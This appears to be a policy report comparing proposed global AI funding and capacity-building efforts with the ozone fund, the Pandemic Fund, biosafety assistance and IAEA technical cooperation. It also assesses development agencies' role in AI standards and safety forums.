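The biggest known violation of the treaty did not appear in official reports. After 2010, when the last countries had to stop making CFC-11, its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north.

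Identifying the country required measurements from much closer stations. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used data from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which sometimes receive air from China. They combined the peaks in CFC-11 with weather models to work out where the air had been. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global increase, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest could have come from places too far from any station for their emissions to be detected.

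The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, probably mainly because of enforcement, given the timing. Foam made in those years will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades.

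The fund had paid China to give up CFCs, but its usual checks did not reveal the new production. Scientists running research stations took about six years to find it. Governments have since been trying to close gaps in the monitoring network. The Executive Committee decided in July 2026 to pilot new monitoring projects, but in November the treaty's members could not agree on terms for countries that might host stations. EcoPortal mentions worries about legal liability and control over data.

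Detection doesn't always lead to a quick solution either. Scientists still measure much more HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, than countries report emitting. In Kigali, governments responded by encouraging each other to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### The Pandemic Fund

The G20 governments backed the creation of the Pandemic Fund in 2022, after COVID-19. The fund pays for preparation because pandemics, unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, cannot be phased out. The World Bank hosts it and holds the money, and the World Health Organization (WHO) leads the technical advice. Contributing governments and those that could receive grants have equal numbers of seats on its board.

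A country applies together with an implementing agency, such as the World Bank, WHO or UNICEF. Experts assess the proposal, and the board decides whether to fund it. The grants pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. If a clinic reports several cases of an unknown fever, a nearby laboratory should be able to test the samples within days, and officials in the capital should see the result. In its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, the fund awarded about $885 million to projects in 75 countries. The World Bank and WHO had estimated that poorer countries needed more than $10 billion a year from abroad.

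Success is hard to show because a well-prepared country may not have a serious outbreak in a given year. The Pandemic Fund therefore relies on measures of capacity. The binding International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and report serious outbreaks. Teams of national and foreign experts score a country from 1 to 5 on abilities such as laboratory testing, and a later team can score it again.

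A high score does not guarantee a good response. A different index, published in 2019, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had many deaths from COVID-19. But a ministry can use the scores to find gaps that money can fix, such as the lack of a laboratory for a certain test.

AI has no equivalent of the health regulations or their scoring system. Experts could fairly easily write a scoring system for the everyday harms that UNDP studies. They might ask whether a ministry knows which AI systems it uses, whether it can switch them off, and whether a citizen wrongly refused a benefit has somewhere to complain. Scoring a country's readiness for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid would be harder, because few countries have experienced one.

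### A global fund for AI

In September 2024 an advisory body of experts from governments, companies and civil society recommended a Global Fund on AI to the UN Secretary-General. The fund was meant to narrow the AI divide by giving poorer countries access to models, computing power and training. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist on the advisory body, warned that delay would risk repeating what happened with climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*.

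Governments did not adopt the proposal. In the Global Digital Compact, which they agreed that same month, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposal into account. Limiting the request to voluntary financing ruled out contributions on anything like the ozone fund's scale from the start.

António Guterres delivered the options for financing AI capacity building in July 2025 in a 20-page report, UN (2025). The aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This is a minimum to reach, whereas the ozone treaty's baselines are upper limits from which countries have to cut down. The UN's page on the commitment, *Objective 5.9*, marks the task as completed on the basis of the report, not the creation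 of a fund.

Guterres called for $3 billion to fund the idea at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, UN News (2026) reported. He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also about three fifths of what governments have pledged to the ozone fund in 35 years. The money would go to skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems".

Months later, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, which was online by July 2026. A cheaper part of the plan, a network to share AI expertise, had made more progress, and more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. Guterres's successor will probably have to raise the money for the fund.

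This is a bad time to ask governments to pay into an AI fund, because large donors are cutting aid. Aid from richer countries fell by 7.1% after inflation in 2024, to $212.1 billion, according to the OECD, which keeps the official count. In mid-2025 the OECD expected a further drop of 9 to 17% that year, as the United States, Germany, Britain and France all made cuts. The AI fund's $3 billion would have been only 1.4% of the aid given in 2024, but a finance ministry that is cutting its aid budget could easily take its contribution from a health or farming programme and announce it as new money for AI.

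The agencies are short of money too. Donors decide in advance how UNDP must spend most of its income, and UNEP still has to raise the funds for the AI report that governments requested in Nairobi. Funding for UNEP's ozone work is more secure. The Executive Committee approved $11.2 million for UNEP's help with compliance in 2025. Even so, governments agreed in Kigali to try shortening one of the ozone treaty's meetings from five days to four and to translate documents with software.

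Contributions to the ozone fund are less certain than the scale suggests. Refindustry reported that some delegations at the meeting that set the previous budget questioned whether contributions were binding. Richer countries argue about this treaty obligation, but it still brought in $525.6 million in new money for 2024 to 2026. No treaty requires countries to contribute to the AI fund.

### How much of the money is for safety?

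Donors already pay for some AI work in poorer countries, separately from the proposed fund. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. It was to support university laboratories and African languages, and to help at least ten countries regulate AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre later co-led the creation of the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, which helps donors coordinate their spending on AI skills and institutions, according to UNDP and BMZ's *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026).

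The G7 group of rich democracies renewed its support for the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in May 2026. UNDP runs the hub with an Italian ministry and 18 partner countries. By June 2026 it had supported 54 innovators and secured 1.5 million hours on AI chips, enough to run about 170 chips for a year, or about three per innovator. A start-up could use that to adapt a small model for a local language, but it couldn't train anything close to the most capable models.

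These programmes mostly help people to build and use AI. UNDP and BMZ end their review of the first year with six priorities: skills, local languages, access to computing power, governance tools and safeguards, environmental sustainability, and partnerships. Only the priority on governance tools and safeguards is mainly about safety, and UNDP and BMZ do not give the spending on each priority. UNDP also lists "trust and safety support" among more than 60 AI projects in over 40 countries without giving it a separate budget.

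The answer also depends on which sense of safety one uses. A good deal of this work could count in the broad sense. An audit of labour conditions in the AI supply chain protects people from harm, as does the free tool that Germany's development bank uses to check its digital projects for risks to privacy and other rights. But almost none of the work concerns safety in the narrow sense, and the review describes no project that tests advanced models for misuse or loss of control. By comparison, Britain alone put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI safety institute.

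Language projects fall somewhere in between. The mobile industry association GSMA reports that its initiative has extended AI to 61 African languages and produced tests of reasoning in five. A model that reasons well in Swahili is more useful, but possibly also more dangerous if its safeguards work only in English. The speakers who work on these projects could also write tests for unsafe answers at little extra cost, but a donor would have to ask for them.

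Donors could make the split visible with a method they already use for climate aid. When they report a project to the OECD, they mark whether reducing emissions is its principal aim, a significant aim or not an aim. A similar marker for AI safety would let anyone add up the safety projects. Researchers have often found that donors overstate their climate aid with the climate marker, so someone would need to check a sample of the labels. For example, a project that trains civil servants to write better prompts should not count as safety just because the training briefly mentions privacy.

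### Why the ozone model doesn't fit advanced AI

The Montreal Protocol controls substances that a chemist can identify. A customs officer with a cheap testing device can check whether a cylinder contains CFCs, even if it is mislabeled. There is no such test for a dangerous AI model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. Fine-tuning a model, or adding a program that lets it act by itself, can also make it more dangerous without changing the computation used for the original training.

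Propane could replace HFCs because shopkeepers want cold drinks and do not care which gas cools them. With AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. No technical panel can recommend a substitute that can help only the bank. A panel can only compare safeguards, which attackers will try to get around.

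The ozone fund also dealt with many small buyers. It has approved more than 10,000 projects because factories and repair shops all over the developing world used the chemicals. By contrast, a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable AI models. Senegal, for example, has no such model to phase out. The companies that develop these models need no help paying to test them. If $3 billion really is less than 1% of one company's revenue, it is too little to change that company's behaviour.

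Having few producers may still make a treaty easier, even if it leaves little for a fund to do. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and the largest, DuPont, helped by coming to support a phase-out. But DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, while an AI company that agrees to hold back a model has nothing comparable to sell.

Calculating a reduction requires a baseline. For HCFCs, a later group of refrigerants, a developing country's baseline is its average production and use in 2009 and 2010, and the country must cut both to 97.5% below that level by 2030. A similar rule for AI, requiring a model to be 97.5% less able to help with a cyberattack than the average model of 2024, would make no sense. A rule could instead forbid the release of models above some level of danger, but governments would have to agree on how to test for it. That would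 probably be difficult, given that the Executive Committee spent seven years discussing the price of converting refrigerator factories.

Military value may be the hardest obstacle to paying governments to limit AI. The ozone treaty allows a few uses of HCFCs to continue for a time after 2030, such as servicing fire protection equipment and making rocket engines, where they serve as solvents. Governments can accept these exceptions because the amounts are small and measurable, but an exception for military AI could cover the most capable models. A government that expects a rival to use AI in war is also unlikely to give it up in return for a grant.

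### What an AI fund could borrow

The method of calculating a grant works better for countries that use AI than for the companies that develop it. If governments agreed that health chatbots must pass a safety test in each language in which a public clinic offers them, a ministry might pay $120,000 for doctors and native speakers to write the test. Grading the answers might cost $40,000 a year, but the ministry would save $10,000 a year because it had fewer mistakes to correct. A two-year grant would be $120,000 plus $30,000 in net costs for each year, or $180,000.

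If a neighbouring country uses the same language, it may be able to use the same test and need only $60,000 for grading. An AI fund could therefore save a lot of money by requiring grant recipients to share their tests, which isn't possible with a refrigerator factory's new equipment. It would have to keep some questions secret, though, or developers could train their models on them.

Small countries could receive a fixed sum, as they do for HFCs, so that governments with few digital policy officials don't spend much of the grant on consultants to calculate its size. A cut-off date would also be useful. The fund might pay to test systems that a ministry bought before the rule existed, but not ones it bought later without asking the supplier for a test.

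The ozone fund's committee, which gives donors and recipients equal votes, is also worth copying because poorer countries might suspect that a fund run by donors would mainly buy products from the donors' companies. A grant for computing power can end up with an American cloud provider. With half the votes, recipients could insist on other suppliers or on more spending for their own testers. They could also vote for more computing power and less testing, which might disappoint people who want the fund to focus on safety.

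But no global AI rule like the health chatbot rule in this example exists yet, so for now a fund for preparedness is the better model. Governments could agree on a short list of abilities, such as keeping a register of AI systems in public services or receiving reports of serious faults, and pay for the ones a country lacks. They could do that without first agreeing on which AI models are dangerous.

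## Helping countries to regulate: lessons from biosafety and nuclear technology

Paying for AI preparedness makes sense only if training and advice leave a country with a regulator that can do its job. There is little evidence on whether they do so for AI, but international agencies have provided similar help with two older technologies. UNEP helped more than a hundred governments prepare to regulate genetically modified crops. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them for misuse.

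### Permission before import

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000 as an addition to the UN biodiversity treaty, and it took effect in September 2003. It covers living modified organisms, which are living things whose genes scientists have altered with modern biotechnology. These include modified maize seed but not maize flour, which cannot grow.

Suppose a company wants to sell farmers abroad maize seed genetically modified to resist insects. Under the Cartagena Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure, the importing government must receive a notice before the first shipment. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days in total to decide. It bases the decision on a risk assessment, which might examine whether the maize could cross with local varieties or kill harmless insects. The government can approve the seed, attach conditions, refuse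 it or ask for more information. Missing a deadline does not count as consent. A simpler procedure applies to maize that people will eat or process rather than plant.

The importing government can make the exporter carry out the risk assessment or pay for it. A poor country can therefore start the process without its own laboratory, but it needs someone who can judge whether the exporter's assessment is sound, and many governments had no one to do this.

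### How many drafts became working law

UNEP started a project in June 2001, with $26.1 million from the GEF, to help up to 100 countries write a national biosafety framework. The framework sets out a country's policy and laws, its procedure for deciding on applications, and its arrangements for inspection and consulting the public. Each country appointed a full-time coordinator and a committee, usually with 10 to 15 members from ministries and other organisations. So many governments asked for help that the GEF later paid for another 30 countries.

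By the project's end in 2007, 98 countries had finished their frameworks, and the total later rose to 123. In *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, Watts (2017) reviewed UNEP's final evaluation of the project for the GEF. The evaluators graded a sample of 37 frameworks and found 23 at least moderately satisfactory. They finished in 2016, late enough to see what had happened to the frameworks.

Only 25 to 30% of the countries had moved steadily towards putting their framework into practice. Another 25 to 30% had taken no significant steps. The remaining 40 to 50% had parts of a framework, such as a law or a responsible authority, but lacked the regulations, procedures or support within government to make it work. If these shares hold for all 123 countries, about 31 to 37 were making steady progress.

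Even the more advanced countries told the evaluators they did not have enough money, especially for laboratory equipment and staff. Of the 37 countries sampled, 11 had a regular way of funding biosafety from their budget, eight had one to some extent, 13 had none and five did not answer.

The situation had not improved much by December 2022, almost two decades after the Protocol took effect. Its member governments met in Montreal that month and, in a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the necessary legal and administrative measures.

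Over the course of its project, UNEP lowered its goal from a working system to a finished draft. An earlier review, the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation's *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005), found that 18 months per country was too short for the project's ambitions and estimated that countries would need 28 to 30 months on average. Finished drafts are easy to count, but a project that measures success this way can report it even when a ministry still has no inspectors.

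Countries needed a separate project to turn a draft into a working system. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* (2012) covers such projects in 15 countries. Eight ran from 2002 to 2006 and seven from 2006 to 2010 or 2011, so each took about as long as the drafting project had expected to take for a hundred countries.

### Why money and workshops were not enough

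UNEP's project spent between $100,000 and $200,000 in each country, but the evaluators found no link between the amount spent and the quality of the framework. Money may still matter, because all of these sums are small for building a regulator. Administration accounted for 33% of the GEF's money for the original project and its two extensions.

Nearly 300 people from 129 countries attended UNEP's four regional workshops in 2002, and 994 attended 13 smaller ones by 2004. The workshops lasted about four days and usually had 60 to 100 participants. According to Watts, they mostly introduced the subject and raised awareness. Four days was hardly enough time for a civil servant to progress from learning what a risk assessment was to finding mistakes in one.

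The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation found the same problem in the national courses, and even less effort to train inspectors and enforcement staff. It recommended longer training for specialists. It also noticed that most countries already had officials who checked plants for disease or assessed the environmental effects of building projects. Few countries had explored whether these officials could also cover modified organisms.

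The drafting project worked best in countries that already had some experience of biosafety and could fit the help into their own systems. Countries with less experience needed more help but got much the same package. UNEP knew little detail about where each country started, because national consultants did the stocktaking.

### The charge that donors took sides

The governments that paid for advice on genetically modified crops disagreed about the crops themselves. The European Union had strict rules, while the United States, whose farmers grew most of the crops, never joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The US aid agency, USAID, funded its own biosafety programme in Africa and Asia, which campaigners accused of preparing the way for American seed companies.

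According to the summary of the GEF Evaluation Office's 2005 *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety*, some critics called the GEF's support "not neutral" because they thought it was against the biotechnology industry, and others because they thought it was against the industry's opponents. These complaints prompted the GEF's governing council to request the evaluation.

The evaluators spoke to an industry coalition and to the Third World Network, and concluded that UNEP, UNDP and the World Bank had tried hard to remain neutral. In a separate survey, 78% of respondents called UNEP's guidance material very consistent with the Protocol, but only 102 of the 500 people sent the questionnaire answered it. The evaluators worked for the GEF, so critics had some reason to discount their conclusion. Complaints from both sides don't prove neutrality, since an adviser could favour the industry in one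 country and its opponents in another.

Training officials on AI could raise the same suspicion. An official who learns about AI regulation from a European trainer may well come home with the EU's AI Act as a template, while a course funded by a cloud company might dwell on the benefits of adoption. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing its course material and funders, and by teaching several countries' laws side by side.

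### The nuclear bargain

The IAEA does development work through its technical cooperation programme, although it is not a development agency. The programme has helped countries get rid of tsetse flies, breed crops with higher yields and control infectious diseases. It also supports nuclear power and safety.

The programme is part of a bargain in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. Under safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and activities, and the IAEA checks the declaration. In return, the treaty gives members the right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses.

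When a hospital wants to offer radiotherapy for cancer, for example, its government can work out a proposal with IAEA staff about a year before the IAEA's board of 35 countries decides on it. If the board approves, the IAEA buys equipment, sends experts and pays for staff to study abroad. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that about 1,600 people a year received such fellowships and that projects lasted three to four years on average.

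Member countries finance most of the programme through voluntary contributions, but each has a target share. The total target for 2024 was €96 million, of which the United States was expected to pay 25% and China nearly 15%. Countries paid 95% of the total, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Of the 177 members, 111 paid their share in full and 50 paid nothing. Those that paid nothing were mostly poor countries with tiny shares, but they also included Spain and New Zealand. Donors added €34 million for projects of their choice.

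Funding for the IAEA's assistance is fairly reliable for a voluntary scheme, with payments reaching at least 92% of the target every year since 2015. A country that gets help with a radiotherapy centre can therefore expect the IAEA to still be available to help ten years later, whereas UNEP's drafting project had an end date.

### Does assistance buy compliance?

Many poorer countries value the IAEA at least partly for its technical assistance. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*, a 1997 audit, found that the United States and other large donors considered safeguards the IAEA's most important function, while most developing countries thought technical assistance was just as important. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, argues that this double role, though it looks contradictory, was pivotal in making the IAEA legitimate and widely accepted.

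Under this bargain, however, a country can receive assistance without having fully accepted safeguards. In 2007, 17 countries and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement received about $6.7 million. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the non-proliferation treaty, received $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. The programme's head said that it did not divide countries into good and bad, and IAEA officials told GAO that they did not restrict help even to countries that the IAEA had found or suspected to have broken their safeguards commitments, such as Iran and Syria.

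His position has some logic, because if the IAEA cut off radiotherapy in a country that blocked its inspectors, cancer patients would suffer and the government might leave the system. But his position also means that assistance can't reward an individual country for good behaviour. At most, assistance gives governments as a group a reason to support an organisation that also inspects them.

### Or does it spread the risk?

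Some nuclear equipment and skills are useful for both medicine and weapons. In 2006 the IAEA refused to help Iran with a reactor near Arak that Iran said would make medical isotopes, because the reactor could also have produced plutonium for weapons. But the IAEA had earlier budgeted about $1.3 million, over American objections, to help Iran complete its nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

American government experts reviewed 1,565 proposals for IAEA projects between 1998 and 2006 and saw some risk of proliferation in 43, or just under 3%. The IAEA approved 34 of these. The true number of risky proposals may have been higher, because the experts had only the title for 97% of the proposals they reviewed. GAO could not tell whether the US State Department had followed up the experts' concerns, because the department had a record of its response in only one case.

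*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) compared IAEA projects since 1972 with countries' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were significantly more likely to seek weapons. Brown and Kaplow believe that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper. But governments already interested in weapons may have asked for this kind of help, and a statistical link can't easily rule that out.

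Other researchers are less worried. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hinder a developing country's ability to build nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the small number of new nuclear powers largely to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. If that is right, the record of civil nuclear programmes is reassuring only while someone keeps monitoring them.

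Disagreement over nuclear assistance is mostly about help with the fuel cycle, not uses such as tsetse fly control. Agencies could sort AI assistance in a similar way. Teaching a regulator to read a test report carries little risk, like teaching a doctor to use an X-ray machine. A course in getting past a model's safeguards against hacking is more like help with the fuel cycle, so the agency should know who is attending and show reviewers more than the course title.

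### What made capacity last

Countries were more likely to build lasting biosafety systems if they put biosafety into their own plans. The governments of the most advanced countries had included it in their national biodiversity strategies, which the evaluators saw as the first step towards public funding. If the national budget does not cover biosafety, trained officials tend to move to other jobs when the foreign money runs out.

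Officials also need cases to work on. The evaluators noted that many national systems were still untested on real applications for modified crops. A committee that has never received an application can't learn from its mistakes, and its members gradually forget their training.

Through the IAEA, a government can invite experts from other countries to examine its nuclear safety regulator. The experts compare the regulator's powers, staff and inspections with the IAEA's safety standards and make recommendations. They can return some years later to see what has changed, which gives the regulator a reason to keep its procedures working. Thailand hosted one of these missions in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

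The IAEA knows less about whether the results of its technical cooperation projects last. In 2009 GAO found that the agency had not updated its measures of the programme's performance since 2002 and had made only limited efforts to track lasting results. In a 2011 follow-up, GAO still thought its recommended improvements could make a substantial difference. The programme's steady funding is therefore a plausible reason for lasting capacity, but nobody had properly measured its effect.

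### What AI training has produced so far

The reports on AI training resemble the early reports on biosafety. In their review of the Hamburg Declaration, a set of commitments on AI and development, UNDP and BMZ call skills the common starting point for nearly everyone involved. FAIR Forward, a German programme, has the most trainees, at 256,000, but most of them probably aren't regulators. The East African Community trained 320 policymakers, an average of 40 for each of its eight member countries. UNDP says it has helped to equip public-sector leaders in more than 80 countries, but doesn't say how many leaders or what they can now do.

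These figures count attendance and come from 13 organisations that reported on their own work. The review lists no law, inspection, safety test or incident response that resulted from the training. The training may still have led to some. Many of the programmes are recent, and UNEP's evaluators needed years to see which countries had made progress.

| Sign of capacity | Biosafety | AI |
|---|---|---|
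| People attending | about 1,300 at UNEP's regional and smaller workshops | 320 policymakers in the East African Community |
| Documents | 123 national frameworks | 26 national assessments in UNDP's 2026 study; a regional strategy in East Africa |
| Laws and procedures | fully in place in about half of the Protocol's member countries | none that UNDP and BMZ attribute to training |
| Regular budget | 11 of 37 countries in the sample | not reported |
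| Tests and inspections | little training for inspectors | not reported |

Readiness assessments such as UNDP's are the closest AI equivalent of the biosafety stocktaking. UNESCO's version covers the law, society, the economy, education and infrastructure, and dozens of countries have used it since 2023. It leads to recommendations, which governments can follow or ignore.

Chile is one of the more encouraging cases. It completed UNESCO's assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated its AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. But Chile had already adopted a national AI policy in 2021, so it might have written a bill without the assessment. The biosafety evidence suggests that outside help usually achieves most in countries that have already begun.

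Better evidence would not be very expensive. Suppose an agency plans to train officials in 20 ministries but has room for only ten ministries this year. It could choose the ten at random and later give officials in all 20 the same test report from a supplier, containing three serious faults. If the trained officials found two faults on average and the untrained officials found one, the agency would have evidence that the training helped, which attendance lists can't provide. It could repeat the exercise two years later to see how many trained officials were still in their jobs.

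### Parliaments

Watts mentions a lack of knowledge among members of parliament as one of the obstacles to lasting biosafety systems, so it makes sense to include parliamentarians in AI training. UNDP helped to organise the first international conference on parliaments and responsible AI, in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. The *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of parliaments, reports more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries. UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* (2026) gives a total of around 70 countries, but these figures again measure only attendance.

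UNDP followed this up on 7 October 2026 with a guidance note, *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*. It aims to give parliaments an accessible overview of what they see as priorities, how they have begun to act and what support they need. Asking parliaments what they need before offering help is an improvement on the biosafety project, which gave very different countries much the same help. However, this does not check whether earlier support worked.

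According to the IPU, Zambia's National Assembly also surveyed all its members and staff before training them, and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in their awareness of AI governance. The survey gives the Assembly a baseline that most training programmes lack. If it repeats the survey after the training, it can measure what people learned, though not yet whether they write better laws.

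More than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI by early 2026, counting committees, inquiries and public consultations as well as laws. Even a good law needs working procedures to put it into practice, and many countries with a biosafety law had none.

### Sharing tests between countries

It will be a long time before most countries can test an advanced AI model themselves, and perhaps they don't need to. Under the IAEA's safeguards, even governments with no nuclear scientists already benefit from the work of shared laboratories. Inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with small cloths, and the IAEA sends the samples to its own laboratory in Austria and to approved laboratories in several countries. These laboratories don't know which country a sample came from.

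Caribbean countries do something similar with medicines. A regional body examines products that a larger regulator has already approved and recommends them to its members. Each government then makes its own decision, so a small health ministry can use the work of a larger regulator and still refuse a product.

Some AI test results should be useful in other countries. If a model can help someone break into a power company's network, it can probably do so from any country, so officials in Lusaka can use the results of a test done in London. A ministry can learn much less about safeguards in one language from a test in another, though Kenya's work on the safety institutes' joint test in Swahili could be useful in Tanzania and Uganda too.

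A shared laboratory would also cost less. If the laboratory needed 12 specialists and the eight members of the East African Community split the bill equally, each country would pay for one and a half. Each would still need perhaps two officials of its own to understand the results and act on them. Even a country that relies entirely on foreign tests needs someone who can notice if a test covered last year's version of the model, or if the company switched on extra filters for the testers.

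Relying on another country's results is cheaper still, but it depends on that country's willingness to share them. An AI safety institute may keep its most worrying findings secret, or its government may withhold results to avoid embarrassing a domestic company. If institutes in two rival countries tested the same model, a result would be less likely to stay hidden, provided the developer gave both access.

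In the biosafety project, UNEP's regional workshops were good at sharing information, but by 2005 they had produced almost no common scientific or legal rules. The exception was in countries joining the EU, which had to adopt EU law to become members. A regional AI laboratory would probably need a similar obligation, such as an agreement that no member buys a model for its hospitals until the laboratory has tested it.

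Such an agreement would cover purchases, but not everything that crosses the border. The Cartagena Protocol has this weakness too, because a farmer can carry modified seed into the next country. The gap is much wider for AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, and no exporter has to notify the government first.

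## Whether the agencies are marginalised in technical forums

Countries that rely on foreign AI tests have an interest in who designs them. Development and environmental agencies advise many of these countries, so it would matter if governments and companies marginalised the agencies in the forums where experts develop tests and standards. But "marginalised" can mean anything from being excluded from a forum to losing an argument in one, and nobody can check whether the agencies are marginalised until the term is defined more precisely.

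### What counts as taking part

The easiest thing to check is an agency's status in the forum, which may be voting member, observer, author of the forum's texts, or absent. Status can mislead, because a respected observer may have more influence than a member that never speaks, so it also helps to check whether the agency helps set the agenda and whether any text changed because of it.

Influence on a text is hard to prove. If UNEP alone asks a committee to add water use to a reporting form and the next draft includes it, UNEP probably caused the change. If ten governments also wanted it, the committee might have added it without UNEP. Few forums publish annotated drafts like those from the Nairobi negotiations, so the answers about influence on texts are the least certain in the table below.

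The European Commission, listed in the table, published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. ITU and UNESCO lead the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, also listed, which coordinates the AI work of UN organisations.

| Forum | Status of the agencies | Agenda | Effect on a text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Absent; the members are nine countries and the EU | None | No sign of any | Outside |
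| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | No vote; at most a liaison | None | No sign of any | Outside, because of the voting rules |
| ITU's standards groups | UNEP is a partner on AI's footprint | Some, on that subject | Possible | Inside on one subject |
| EU code of practice | Not among the authors | None | No sign of any | Outside |
| AI summits | Absent from the guest list at Bletchley, partners by Paris and New Delhi | Some, through side initiatives | Unclear | Visible, but not in the safety work |
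| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Participants, under ITU and UNESCO | Shared | Likely, in texts for the UN itself | Inside |
| Global Dialogue | Hosts of two of the four thematic sessions | Little | UNEP's main request is missing from the headline conclusions | Present, with little influence |

An agency may be absent from a technical forum because it never asked for a seat or had nothing useful to contribute, so absence does not always mean exclusion. An agency that tried to take part and failed would be better evidence of marginalisation.

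### The safety institutes' network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) also named Germany and Italy as potential members, but the list was still the same in December 2025.

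The network's mission statement, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes the members as the leaders of safety institutes and government offices. UNDP and the World Bank are neither, so the founders' definition of membership excluded them. There is no sign that either applied and was refused.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the trade press noted in a headline (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes.

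The network's change of name from safety to measurement makes little difference to UNEP and other environmental agencies, because its members want to measure what advanced models can do, not how much electricity those models use.

Kenya is the only African member of the international AI safety network. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that the country sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, to the launch. Kenya later took part in the joint test that included Swahili. A poorer country can therefore join the network and do technical work there without help from a UN agency.

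UNDP is linked to the network through the article it wrote with South Korea's institute. In it, Song and colleagues propose measurable thresholds for how well an AI system must support a language, and they want developers to build multilingual safety tests into their work. The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, had already tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, invented answers and abilities in several languages. UNDP's article came out 15 months later, so it cannot have put languages on the agenda. It could still influence the next test if the institutes adopted the thresholds.

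### USAID's $3.8 million

USAID was more closely connected to the network than other aid agencies were. At the San Francisco meeting, the US government announced that USAID was designating $3.8 million that fiscal year for AI in its partner countries. The government counted this money towards "more than $11 million" from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI). The network's members were worried about the use of such content for fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material.

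USAID's share was about a third of the total, but only part of it was for research on synthetic content, so the headline total overstated the funding for that research. The rest of USAID's share was for training and for putting "safe and responsible AI" to use. The announcement did not give the split.

President Trump froze most foreign aid on 20 January 2025, two months after the announcement. His administration then cancelled most of USAID's programmes, and the agency stopped running aid on 1 July. It is unclear whether USAID paid out any of the $3.8 million. Designating money only sets it aside, and two months is a short time to choose recipients and sign contracts.

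USAID had never been a member of the network, as the AI safety institute in the Department of Commerce held the US seat. The network therefore lost a promised contribution but kept all ten members and went on testing. An agency that contributes only money has a weak position in a technical forum, because the others can continue with the same agenda when the money stops.

### Standards committees and the EU code

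On the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, each participating country has one vote, which it casts through its national standards body. An international organisation can join as a liaison and comment on drafts, but it cannot vote. UNDP therefore could not be a full member, however strong its technical expertise. This rule applies to every international organisation and does not single out development agencies.

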